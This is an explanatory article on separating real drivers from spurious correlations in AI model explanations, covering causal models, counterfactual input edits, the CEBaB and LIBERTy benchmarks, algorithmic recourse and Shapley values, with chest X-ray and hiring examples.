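# Separating real drivers from spurious correlations when explaining AI models: counterfactual tests and causal and mechanistic priors

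## What it means for something to drive a model's output

An explanation of an AI model's output identifies a property of the input that mattered or a part of the model that produced the output. Many explanations rest on correlation. An investigator sees that a feature accompanies high outputs and names it as the reason, although it may only accompany the real reason. A *driver* of an output is something that, when changed with everything else handled in a stated way, changes the output. A *spurious correlate* varies with the output but does not produce it. To tell them apart, researchers change one thing and record what happens to the output, and they draw on prior knowledge about what can cause what.

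Suppose two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a classifier that gives each image a pneumonia score between 0 and 1. The larger hospital's scanner stamps a code in the corner of every image, and the smaller hospital's scanner doesn't. The larger hospital also treats many patients on ventilators, who catch pneumonia on its wards, so 40% of its images come from people with the disease, compared with 10% at the smaller one. After training, images with the code get much higher scores than images without it. This could happen because the classifier relies on the code, or because it ignores the code and responds only to the lungs.

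The same worry arises with real classifiers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 radiographs to test how well pneumonia classifiers carry over between three hospital systems. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recounts how a classifier meant to detect a collapsed lung can instead learn to detect the chest drain used to treat it, a tube that shows clearly on the film. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites one network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, where 1 means every sick patient ranks above every healthy one and 0.5 is no better than chance.

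### What the model uses and what causes the disease

The features a classifier uses to compute a pneumonia score may not be causes of pneumonia, but people confuse the two. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes this confusion in business research, where researchers take a result of the form "the prediction rises with this feature" and report it as "the outcome rises with this feature". A feature may affect the model's output, the real outcome, both, or neither.

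| | Causes pneumonia | Does not cause pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier uses it** | A tumour that blocks an airway, if its outline raises the score | The hospital marker; the white patch that pneumonia leaves on the film |
| **The classifier does not use it** | A weakened immune system, which the image does not show | The format of the printed date, which differs between the hospitals |

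The date format is a spurious correlate. It varies with the score because it varies with the hospital, but changing it would not change the score. The cell above it contains the white patch and the marker, which should be treated differently. The white patch is an effect of pneumonia, not a cause, but it is the sign a doctor looks for. The marker is a *shortcut*, a feature the model uses that predicts the label in the training data but is not related to it in the intended way. So using a feature that doesn't cause the label is not necessarily a mistake, and someone has to decide which of these features count as proper evidence.

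What belongs in each column also depends on what "the outcome" is. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. If so, the image causes the label. Editing the image would not change a laboratory result, so in that case the disease causes the image. But it could change a label that a radiologist assigns by looking at the film, so for that outcome the white patch moves into the left column. Labels from radiology reports are harder to place, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

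Suppose an explanation method correctly attributes a 0.3-point increase in a patient's score to the marker. A doctor may find this absurd, but the explanation is right and the model is at fault. An explanation that attributed the increase to the lungs would seem more sensible but would be wrong. A *faithful* explanation identifies what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible.

### The basic vocabulary

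A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, distinguishes the causal model of the world, which generates the data, from the causal model of the AI system. The X-ray case needs both:

- Hospital: H = 1 for the larger hospital, 0 for the smaller.
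- Disease: D = 1 with probability 0.4 if H = 1, and with probability 0.1 if H = 0.
- Marker: M = H.
- Lung patch: L = D (a simplification, since real pneumonia does not always show).
- Score: S = 0.1 + 0.5L + 0.3M.

The first four lines describe the world, and the last describes the classifier. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) draws a similar diagram for medical scans in general, in which the disease causes one part of the image and another part comes from the patient's group.

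Marked images have an average score of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.60, and unmarked ones average 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, a gap of 0.45. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes; setting M to 1 is written do(M = 1). Here the investigator adds the marker to an image or erases it, whichever hospital the image came from. Going from do(M = 0) to do(M = 1) raises the score by 0.30 on every image. The other 0.15 of the gap exists because marked images come from a hospital with more pneumonia. A second classifier, S = 0.1 + 0.8L, ignores the marker. Its scores still average 0.24 higher on marked images than on unmarked ones, but editing the marker doesn't change them.

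The hospital is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables, here the marker and the disease. *RoentMod* (2025) describes the same pattern in real archives. Institutions, and care settings within one institution, differ in how their images look and in how many of their patients are ill, so a model can use an incidental mark to predict disease.

A *mediator* is a variable on the path between two others, as the lung patch is between disease and score. A cause can affect an output by several routes, and the *total effect* counts all of them. If Y(a) is the output after setting the cause to a, the total effect of moving from a′ to a is the average of Y(a) minus the average of Y(a′). The hospital's total effect on the score is 0.45. If the investigator switches the hospital but holds the marker fixed, the score rises by only 0.15, which is the *direct effect*. "Direct" here means only "not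 through the mediator under study", since the 0.15 still travels through the disease and the lung patch. The direct effect and the effect through the marker add up to the total effect because the score equation is a plain sum. They would not if the marker counted only in images that also showed a patch.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and selecting cases by it gives a misleading picture of how those variables are related. The score is a collider because the lung patch and the marker both affect it. If an investigator studies only images that scored above 0.35, an unmarked image is included only if it shows a patch (0.6), while a marked image is included even without one (0.4). All the unmarked images in this selection therefore come from sick patients, but only 40% of the marked ones do, so the marker looks like a sign of health. Castro and colleagues describe a real example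 in which doctors order biopsies only for skin lesions that look suspicious, so a data set with biopsy labels misrepresents skin lesions in general.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and evidence from a lower level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with refusal, where a language model (a network that generates text piece by piece) declines a harmful request. The candidate causes in this example are *activations*, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input.

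At the level of association, the investigator only observes. They collect prompts, note which ones the model refused, and check whether the activations h at some layer predict refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, an outside classifier can decode refusal from this layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses anything the layer contains. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. That concept would then be a confounder, like the hospital in the X-ray case.

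At the level of intervention, the investigator overwrites h with a chosen value h̃, runs the rest of the computation, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that changing these activations changes refusal on the tested prompts. It does not show that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network may also be able to produce refusal, or that the result will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal). An edit can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without touching anything necessary for it. Joshi and colleagues found in a pilot audit that published claims are often worded more strongly than this.

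The counterfactual level concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak prompt x₀ produced activations h₀ and the model complied, the question is what change to h₀ would have made it refuse. The standard way to answer this is to infer the background conditions of that run from what happened, change the variable in question, and recompute the output with the background conditions held fixed. A successful answer supports a claim only about that run.

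The background conditions matter because most language models pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model makes a single choice to refuse or comply with each harmful prompt, and an edit to its activations lowers its compliance rate from 30% to 10%. The probability that the edit would have stopped a particular harmful reply depends on whether the randomness is held fixed. Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 decides each reply, and the model complies when the number is below its compliance rate. The harmful reply then came from a number below 0.3. If the edited model uses the same number, there is a 1/3 chance that it is also below 0.1, so the edit would have stopped the reply with probability 2/3. If the edited model draws a new number, the probability is 0.9. Both assumptions predict the same rates of 30% and 10%, so data on those rates cannot show which assumption is right.

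Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) state their choice of noise model explicitly in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They model the sampler as adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate word's score and picking the word with the highest total. They infer which random numbers could have produced an observed text, then reuse those numbers in the altered model. (For a two-way choice this yields the 2/3.) They acknowledge that other noise models would fit equally well, and justify theirs by precedent and simplicity. When they compared texts under the same noise, they found that edits aimed at one property, such as gender, also altered unrelated completions.

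The X-ray classifier has no random step, so its counterfactuals are easy to compute. If we erase the marker from one patient's image and run the classifier again, the new score is the one it would have given without the marker. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims about networks are really interventional, because the usual experiments lack a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for questions about raw activations in a network whose randomness is fixed. The network's code is itself a structural model, and once the input and random numbers are recorded, there is nothing left to infer. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. For example, "Had the model not recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which activations count as recognising harm.

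### Why networks suit causal tests, and why doubts remain

A researcher with full access to a network can inspect every intermediate value in its computation, change any of them, run the rest unchanged, and compare the outputs. Doctors cannot make this kind of comparison, because they cannot treat the same patient at two hospitals at the same time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that many rival theories of causation arose because counterfactuals are so hard to obtain in settings like clinical trials, and that this reason does not apply to networks.

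Even with complete access to a model, it can be unclear what drives its output, partly because causes can be redundant. Mueller illustrates this with an old philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so a test that removes one candidate at a time would wrongly suggest that neither rock matters. In a variant called *preemption*, the second cause acts only if the first one fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that an unchanged output after a part is removed does not show that the part plays no role. It is less clear how often exact ties like Suzy and Billy's occur. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated one in a large language model, where parallel causes more often add up and each has a measurable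 effect.

Preemption, in which one cause keeps a backup cause from taking full effect, is well documented. GPT-2, an early language model, can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A known group of *attention heads*, small units that move information from one position in the input to another, has a large effect on that choice. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head adds to the model's preference for the right name. One backup head contributes 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 when the main group is disabled.

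The size of an effect also depends on the direction of the experiment. In the same study, inserting the normal activation of one main head into a run on an altered sentence raised the preference by 2.575, but replacing that activation during a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. Both figures are correct. The head matters less when the rest of the network is also processing the normal sentence, and the difference of 2.281 comes from the head's interaction with the rest of the network.

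The ambiguity in the X-ray case also arises in a real study. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in an image network that attended mainly to the top-left corner, where text is often stamped, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the corner dropped in 158 of the 200. They then deleted the head from a classifier for chest diseases. The diagnosis changed in 10 images, and no more often where the head had attended to the corner (4.9%) than elsewhere (5.2%). When they also deleted two other suspect heads, the diagnosis changed in 9.8% of the images where the first head had attended to the corner and 11.7% of the others.

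Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text signal redundantly, in more heads than the three they found. That may be right, but they would have got the same figures if the classifier's diagnosis never depended on the text. The painting experiment shows that the text controls where a head attends, and the deletion experiment shows that the head has no special effect on the diagnosis for those images. Neither shows that the text affects the diagnosis. A simpler and more informative test, as in the invented case, is to remove the text, leave the network alone, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

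### Choosing the candidates

Somebody had to propose "the marker" as a candidate cause before anyone could erase it. The mathematics of causation starts after that step and cannot check it. Medicine has the same problem. Whether obesity causes early death has no single answer until someone says which change in weight they mean, because people lose weight through exercise, surgery and illness, with different consequences for survival.

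The phrase "removing the marker" is just as imprecise. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with flat grey. The head's attention to the lungs rose almost eightfold, but its attention to the corner also rose, because a grey square on an X-ray is itself a high-contrast object, so they switched to realistic texture. Even this better edit removes both the letters and the local contrast, and local contrast was the corner property that correlated with the head's behaviour across images. It is therefore still unclear whether the head responds to writing or to any small patch of high contrast. Pasting meaningless strokes of equal contrast into the same corner would help to settle this.

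Language models leave much more room for choice in defining the variables. "Truthfulness" can mean several things, and researchers who study a model's written reasoning disagree on whether to treat a word, a sentence or a whole step as the cause. An experiment can also find only the causes on its list of candidates, so a study that tests only markers and lungs can't show that the classifier relies on the bed frame. Karimi accepts that no division into variables is correct for every purpose.

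Once someone has defined the marker and the edit, whether the edit changes the score is a fact that anyone with the model can check, so causal findings about networks are not arbitrary. Choosing the definitions does take judgement. Investigators can state each variable in words, have people inspect a sample of edited cases to see whether the edit changed the intended thing and little else, and publish the labelling procedure with the code so that others can dispute it.

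### Causal and mechanistic priors

Some questions require knowledge that experiments on the network can't provide. A *causal prior* is an outside assumption about which variables in the data cause which. So far we have assumed that patients at the larger hospital catch pneumonia on its wards. Suppose instead that local doctors send people there because they have pneumonia. Then the disease influences the choice of hospital, and the hospital still determines the marker. We can't distinguish the two explanations using records of disease, hospital and marker, because in both cases marked images come with more disease and the link vanishes within either hospital. Someone who knows the referral rules could tell which explanation is right. Karimi lists this as a general limit, since several causal graphs often fit even unlimited observational data equally well.

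The right test depends on the direction of causation. To find out what score a patient would have received at the smaller hospital, the investigator has to change the marker and perhaps the lungs too if the wards cause the disease, but only the marker if the disease causes the referral. In both cases, erasing the marker alone measures how much the classifier relies on it, so answering this simplest question about the model doesn't require a causal graph of the world. Such a graph becomes more necessary as the questions get more ambitious. Karimi argues that even partial causal knowledge helps, because a change of setting typically alters one causal mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

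A *mechanistic prior* is an assumption about the internal workings of a model or of the process it models. Muhumuza and Kalenzi relied on one when they looked for heads that carry the text signal among those with unusually concentrated attention. If the signal travels through heads with diffuse attention, that search will miss it. Another common assumption is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Identifiability results give the conditions under which evidence of this kind singles out one answer.

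Investigators tend to start with the input, where tests need the fewest assumptions. They change one factor, keep the rest fixed, and compare the outputs. Next they score many features at once, using a causal graph to decide which features should change together. Both steps look only at inputs and outputs. To study the network's internals, investigators set internal activations and observe the output, then test whether the network responds to such changes as a proposed algorithm would. These tests rely on assumptions about how networks encode concepts. Where engineers already know the mechanism, they can build it into the model and avoid part of the search. When a model outputs written reasons for its answers, those reasons are another kind of explanation to test. All of these results need a check that the method itself did not produce them, and finding unknown shortcuts in real classifiers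 and language models is a harder test of these methods.

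## Changing one factor in the input

Erasing the hospital marker from an X-ray is an easy test to set up, because nothing else in the image depends on it. Other factors are harder to isolate. Someone who suspects that a hiring model relies on gender can change "he" to "she" in a CV, but the applicant's gender may also have affected the education and career that the CV describes.

A test that changes one factor has five steps:

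1. Choose the factor and the two values to compare.
2. Decide what else may change along with it.
3. Produce the altered input.
4. Check that the factor changed and that nothing else changed by accident.
5. Run the model on both inputs and compare the outputs.

The second step needs at least a rough causal graph. Suppose the factor is education. An applicant's age affects both their education and their experience, so it is a confounder and should stay fixed. Experience is a mediator if a longer education delays or advances a career. In that case, experience should change with education if the investigator wants the total effect of education, and stay fixed if they want the direct effect. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) includes these rules in the instructions for the language model that edits the input.

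### Average and individual effects

Researchers who study text models call such a factor a *concept*, meaning something a reader would recognise in the text whatever words express it. The *causal concept effect* of changing concept C from c to c′ on a model f is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where X is an input from the process that generates the data and E is the average over such inputs. In the X-ray example, this is the 0.30 from editing the marker, not the 0.45 gap between marked and unmarked images.

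The *individual causal concept effect* concerns one input x:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here u stands for the background conditions that produced x, such as the applicant's other circumstances and writing style. If f gives a probability for each of several classes, both effects are lists with one number per class.

An investigator can't average over every way the altered CV might have read, so they produce one altered text x̃, or a few, and use f(x̃) − f(x) as the estimate. If the model is deterministic, any error in the estimate comes from x̃.

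### Direct and total effect in a CV

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated artificial CVs from explicit equations. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate) and equals 0.4 × (race + age + gender) plus noise, rounded to a whole number. Race and age have numerical codes, and gender is 1 for men and 0 for women. Experience runs from 0 to 2 and equals 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education plus noise. The equations are crude, but they specify exactly which attributes affect which others, and by how much, so an example can be worked in full.

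Suppose a man's race and age contribute 1.2 to his education score, being a man contributes 0.4, and noise contributes 0.2. The total is 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Had he been a woman with the same race, age and noise, the total would have been 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Education also affects experience. If age and noise each contribute 0.5 to the experience score, the change in education lowers that score from 1.6 to 1.3. After rounding, the applicant has 6 to 10 years of experience instead of 11 to 25.

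In an invented example, a hiring model gives the original CV a score of 0.70. The score is 0.69 if only the stated gender changes, and 0.58 if education and experience change with it. The direct effect of gender is 0.69 − 0.70 = −0.01, and the total effect is 0.58 − 0.70 = −0.12.

An employer who wants to know whether the model penalises women for being women should look first at the direct effect, which, as with the marker, can be measured without a causal graph of the world. The total effect is how much the applicant's score would have changed if they had been a woman from the start. It matters to anyone worried that the model passes on existing inequalities, but the estimate is only as accurate as the equations for education and experience.

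A useful fourth CV to test would be that of a man with the bachelor's degree and the shorter career. If it scored 0.59, the direct effect and the effect through the career would add up to −0.12. If it scored 0.65, the model would be scoring the same shorter career 0.07 lower for a woman than for a man. Comparing only the original two CVs, whose scores differ by 0.01, would not reveal this.

### Where the altered input comes from

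Investigators have five main ways to obtain an altered input, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Source of the altered input | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A search for the nearest input that flips the decision | Features can vary independently, and the distance measure reflects what counts as a small change |
| An edit by a person | The editor changes the factor and preserves everything that should stay |
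| An edit by a language model | The same, and the language model can work out what should change along with the factor |
| A similar real case with the other value | The pool contains a close match, and the similarity measure covers the confounders |
| Regeneration from a known causal model | The equations and noise terms are the ones that produced the original |

The same approaches extend to images, including medical scans, and to tests of the reasons that language models state for their answers.

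The first large-scale test for text used human edits. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different. A review that praised the lobster but complained of a rude waiter might become one that praised both. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

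Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to measure what a model responded to. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict star ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's prediction by an average of 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings of the same texts. The same change in service raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98, so the model reacted more strongly to service than people did.

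Abraham and colleagues also used the measured effects to grade explanation methods. The best was a simple baseline that compared the model's output on the original review with its output on another real review that had the desired combination of aspects. Only two of the six established methods matched it on any measure.

Gat and colleagues later asked ChatGPT to do the editing. With three examples in the prompt, its edits gave effects with an average error of 0.30 relative to those from the human edits, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for a random match. Matching's error came mainly from a shortage of good candidates, and it fell to 0.09 when the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than editing with ChatGPT. Both approaches improved when the researchers averaged over ten altered texts instead of one.

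However, CEBaB is an easy test for an editor because its causal graph has no arrows between the four aspects. In this graph, for example, better food never improves the service. The direct and total effects of an aspect are therefore the same, so an editor is right to leave the other aspects unchanged.

### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a known causal model

Toker and colleagues made the test harder by writing the causal model themselves. They built three data sets:

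- Interviews between a nurse and a personnel officer, from which a model predicts no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence (1,317 pairs of texts).
- Posts on a medical forum, from which a model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza (932 pairs).
- Personal statements from job applicants, which a model rates on a three-step scale (998 pairs).

To generate a text, the researchers draw the noise terms and compute the concepts in causal order. They also draw a persona, such as a hobby or a career motive, and a template, which for the posts and statements comes from real examples. GPT-4o then writes the text, with random sampling switched off so that the same inputs always give the same text. For the counterfactual, they keep the noise, persona and template, set one concept to a new value, recompute whatever depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. The researchers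 recorded the background conditions, so nobody has to infer them.

Toker and colleagues compared eight methods for explaining five models. They trained three small models on the data (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and only prompted two general ones (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). One method had the language model Gemini edit the text. Five looked for matching texts and averaged over the best three matches. LEACE erased a concept from the model's activations, and ConceptSHAP divided credit for the model's predictions among the concepts.

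They graded the methods in two ways. The *error distance* between the estimated effect and the reference effect is the average of three measures: the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, the difference in their direction and the difference in their size. A perfect method scores 0. *Order-faithfulness* measures how often the explanation correctly orders the effects of two changes to the same text, such as a new degree and a new age, on each class. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Order-faithfulness also suits methods whose importance scores have no natural scale.

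The table gives averages over the models and data sets for the seven methods that can explain a single output. An *encoder* is a network that turns text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match by predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
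| Match by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by an encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edit by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data and trained models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

ConceptSHAP only ranks concepts by their overall importance. Its order-faithfulness on that task was 0.33 to 0.45, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 for matching by the fine-tuned encoder.

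Even the best method puts about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order, and edits by a language model do no better than guessing. Gat and colleagues proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts correctly on average, whereas a hidden confounder can mislead any method that uses only observed data. They assumed that predictions on the altered texts match, on average, those that a true intervention would produce, but the edits in LIBERTy evidently did not meet that condition.

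### Why the ranking reversed

Language-model edits did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think that language models scored well on CEBaB partly because they edit reviews much as the people who wrote its references did, by changing a few words. LIBERTy's references come from a causal model, in which changing an applicant's gender can also change their degree. A language model has to guess at such consequences when it edits a text, while matched texts come from the same causal model and already include them.

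That explanation is plausible for the CVs, but it can't be the only one. In the disease data, only two symptoms (sensitivity to light and nasal congestion) affect another symptom, so the editor has very little to guess. Yet the edits did worst on this data, with an error of 0.67 and order-faithfulness of 0.36.

Another possible reason is that GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch. In one published pair, a nurse changes from male to female and, as the graph allows, moves from psychiatric care to intensive care. The new version also drops the name James and a story about first training for a higher licence. The reference effect includes the model's reaction to such incidental changes. A light edit that preserves these details may give a smaller effect, which could be more useful to someone who wants to isolate gender.

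The choice of prompt made little difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data and adopted the one they described as the best, which names the confounders and mediators. In their results, it had a slightly higher error than a prompt that lists all the concepts (0.57 against 0.54), and both had much higher errors than the best matching method.

The winning method's error was only 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa, which is closely related to the encoder that did the matching, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, not much better than the 0.52 and 0.53 of the next best methods. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues had tried a similar method, with an encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating, and it did no better than a random match. An encoder trained on the label tends to place texts with similar labels close together, so the matched text may get a similar output for that reason alone, which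 would make large effects look small.

Editing the input still seems the natural way to measure a direct effect, since the investigator wants everything else to stay the same and can read the edited input to check that it did. Matching is more attractive for total effects, if the pool of real cases is large and the investigator knows which concepts to match on. LIBERTy doesn't settle whether editing is the better choice for direct effects, because its reference values are total effects.

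### How strongly models respond to demographic factors

Toker and colleagues also use the LIBERTy pairs to measure how much a model responds to each factor. They add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so 0 means no response and 2 means a complete switch from one class to another. In the nurse interviews, changing gender has a true effect of 1.271 on the label. Qwen, which was trained on the data, had a response of 1.314, compared with 0.594 for GPT-4o and 0.227 for Llama. Toker and colleagues suggest that developers trained the general models to disregard demographic factors.

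Their full figures support this only in part. Llama's responses to all seven factors in the nurse data lie between 0.208 and 0.227, so it was about as unresponsive to the nurse's department as to gender. GPT-4o's response to race was larger than the true effect (0.724 against 0.484). In the CV data, GPT-4o's responses to gender and education were both about half the true effects (0.208 against 0.369 for gender, and 0.679 against 1.357 for education). Gender affects the true rating of a CV only through education and what follows from it, so a weak response to education could explain the weak response to gender without any special training. Changing only the stated gender would help distinguish the two explanations.

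All the texts and graphs in LIBERTy are synthetic. Thirteen annotators checked a sample and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, though only 84.7% in the CVs, and they rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility. Toker and colleagues argue that the graphs needn't be true, because an explanation has to match the model, not the world. That is a fair defence of the grading, but it is much less certain that the same methods would perform best on texts written by people, or with different graphs, because the ranking of methods changed so completely between CEBaB and LIBERTy.

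### Nearest counterfactuals and impossible cases

Rather than choosing a factor in advance, an investigator can start from the decision and search for the smallest change to the input that would reverse it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such *nearest counterfactuals* as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. For an input x and a desired output y′, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

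λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is a distance and the weight λ rises until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to each student's data that would give an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search set race to values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although race is coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two codes, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4. They got sensible values by dividing each feature's change by its typical spread and adding up the results, which also favours changing few features. The same student then needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with no change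 in grades.

For both of the Black students in the example, the final counterfactual changed their exam score and also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. Race may also have affected the other students' predictions, even though their counterfactuals left it unchanged. Wachter and colleagues point out that the search returns only one way of changing the output, so a factor missing from a nearest counterfactual can still be a driver.

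A better distance measure does not remove every impossible case. Each feature may have a reasonable value while the combination makes no sense, such as a 24-year-old with 20 years of experience. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They defend this for people checking their records for mistakes, where the assumption is reasonable because correcting a mistyped income changes nothing else about the person.

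Changing one factor works less well as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that approves a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. A nearest counterfactual might raise the salary by $25,000 and leave the balance unchanged. But if people save 30% of their salary, $22,500 of this applicant's balance comes from salary and $2,500 from elsewhere. A raise of $10,000 would then be enough, because a salary of $85,000 would bring the balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

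Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail when the other effects of a change are ignored. A farmer who follows such advice and moves a rice paddy uphill will also expose the crop to lower temperatures, which may cancel the benefit.

*Causal recourse* searches for the cheapest set of actions A instead of the nearest input:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here h is the model's decision and F is the set of equations that turn noise terms into features. F⁻¹ recovers this person's noise terms from their features, and F_A recomputes the features after the actions. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a nearest counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if the changed features don't affect other features.

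The method requires a strong causal prior: the full equations, a unique set of noise terms for each person and no hidden confounders. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also reports a later method that needs only the causal graph and finds actions that will work with high probability.

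*Backtracking counterfactuals* handle the causal model differently. An intervention on the applicant's savings overrides the equation for savings. A backtracking counterfactual leaves every equation intact and asks what different background conditions would have led to the other decision. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a version called BRACE, which minimises

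d_X(x, x′) + λ d_U(u, u′) subject to h(x′) = y′

where u and u′ are the noise terms behind the original and altered inputs. With λ = 0 this is the nearest counterfactual again. As λ grows, the search cares more about keeping the background conditions similar and less about keeping the features similar. BRACE needs the same strong assumptions about the causal model as causal recourse.

Fatemi and colleagues tested BRACE on a simple loan classifier. A 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months was classified as high-risk. The nearest counterfactual and causal recourse both suggested shortening the loan to 32.8 months, which would raise her monthly payment (ignoring interest) from about $90 to $131. With λ = 1.2, BRACE suggested borrowing $3,736 over 33.3 months, or about $112 a month. Fatemi and colleagues consider this easier to act on. It does look more realistic, but the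 user has to choose λ, and λ = 1 gives about $124 a month.

The less realistic answer is more informative for finding drivers. Shortening the loan and changing nothing else reverses the decision, so the loan's length is a driver for this applicant. BRACE's answer changes the amount and the length together, so the final decision alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

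## Scoring input features with a causal graph

When two features change together and a model's decision flips, dividing the credit between them requires a rule. The usual choice is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

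The calculation reveals the features one at a time, in a random order, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, S is a set that does not include feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Two features have only two orders, so each score is the average of two numbers. The scores add up to the output minus the average output, a property called *completeness*.

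Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the investigator has to fill in the absent features and average the results. There are three main ways to do this:

- *Marginal* Shapley values draw the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones.
- *Conditional* Shapley values draw them from cases that match the known ones.
- *Causal* Shapley values set the known features by intervention in a causal graph of the world and let the absent ones respond, so v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

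Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" because it sets the model's inputs directly. The designers of SHAP, the software that made these scores popular, added to the confusion by defining the scores conditionally but approximating them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*).

### When the model reads only one of two correlated features

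The pneumonia classifier S = 0.1 + 0.8L ignores the hospital marker. If each hospital supplies half the images, a quarter of all images show a lung patch and the average score is 0.30. An image with both a marker and a patch scores 0.90, which is 0.60 above the average, and this difference is divided between the two features.

Under the marginal method, knowing that an image has a marker leaves the expected score at 0.30, so the marker gets no credit and the patch gets the full 0.60. Under the conditional method, revealing the marker first raises the expected score by 0.12, to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, because 40% of marked images show a patch. Revealing it after the patch adds nothing. The marker's credit is the average of these two gains, 0.06, which is a tenth of the total even though the classifier does not use the marker.

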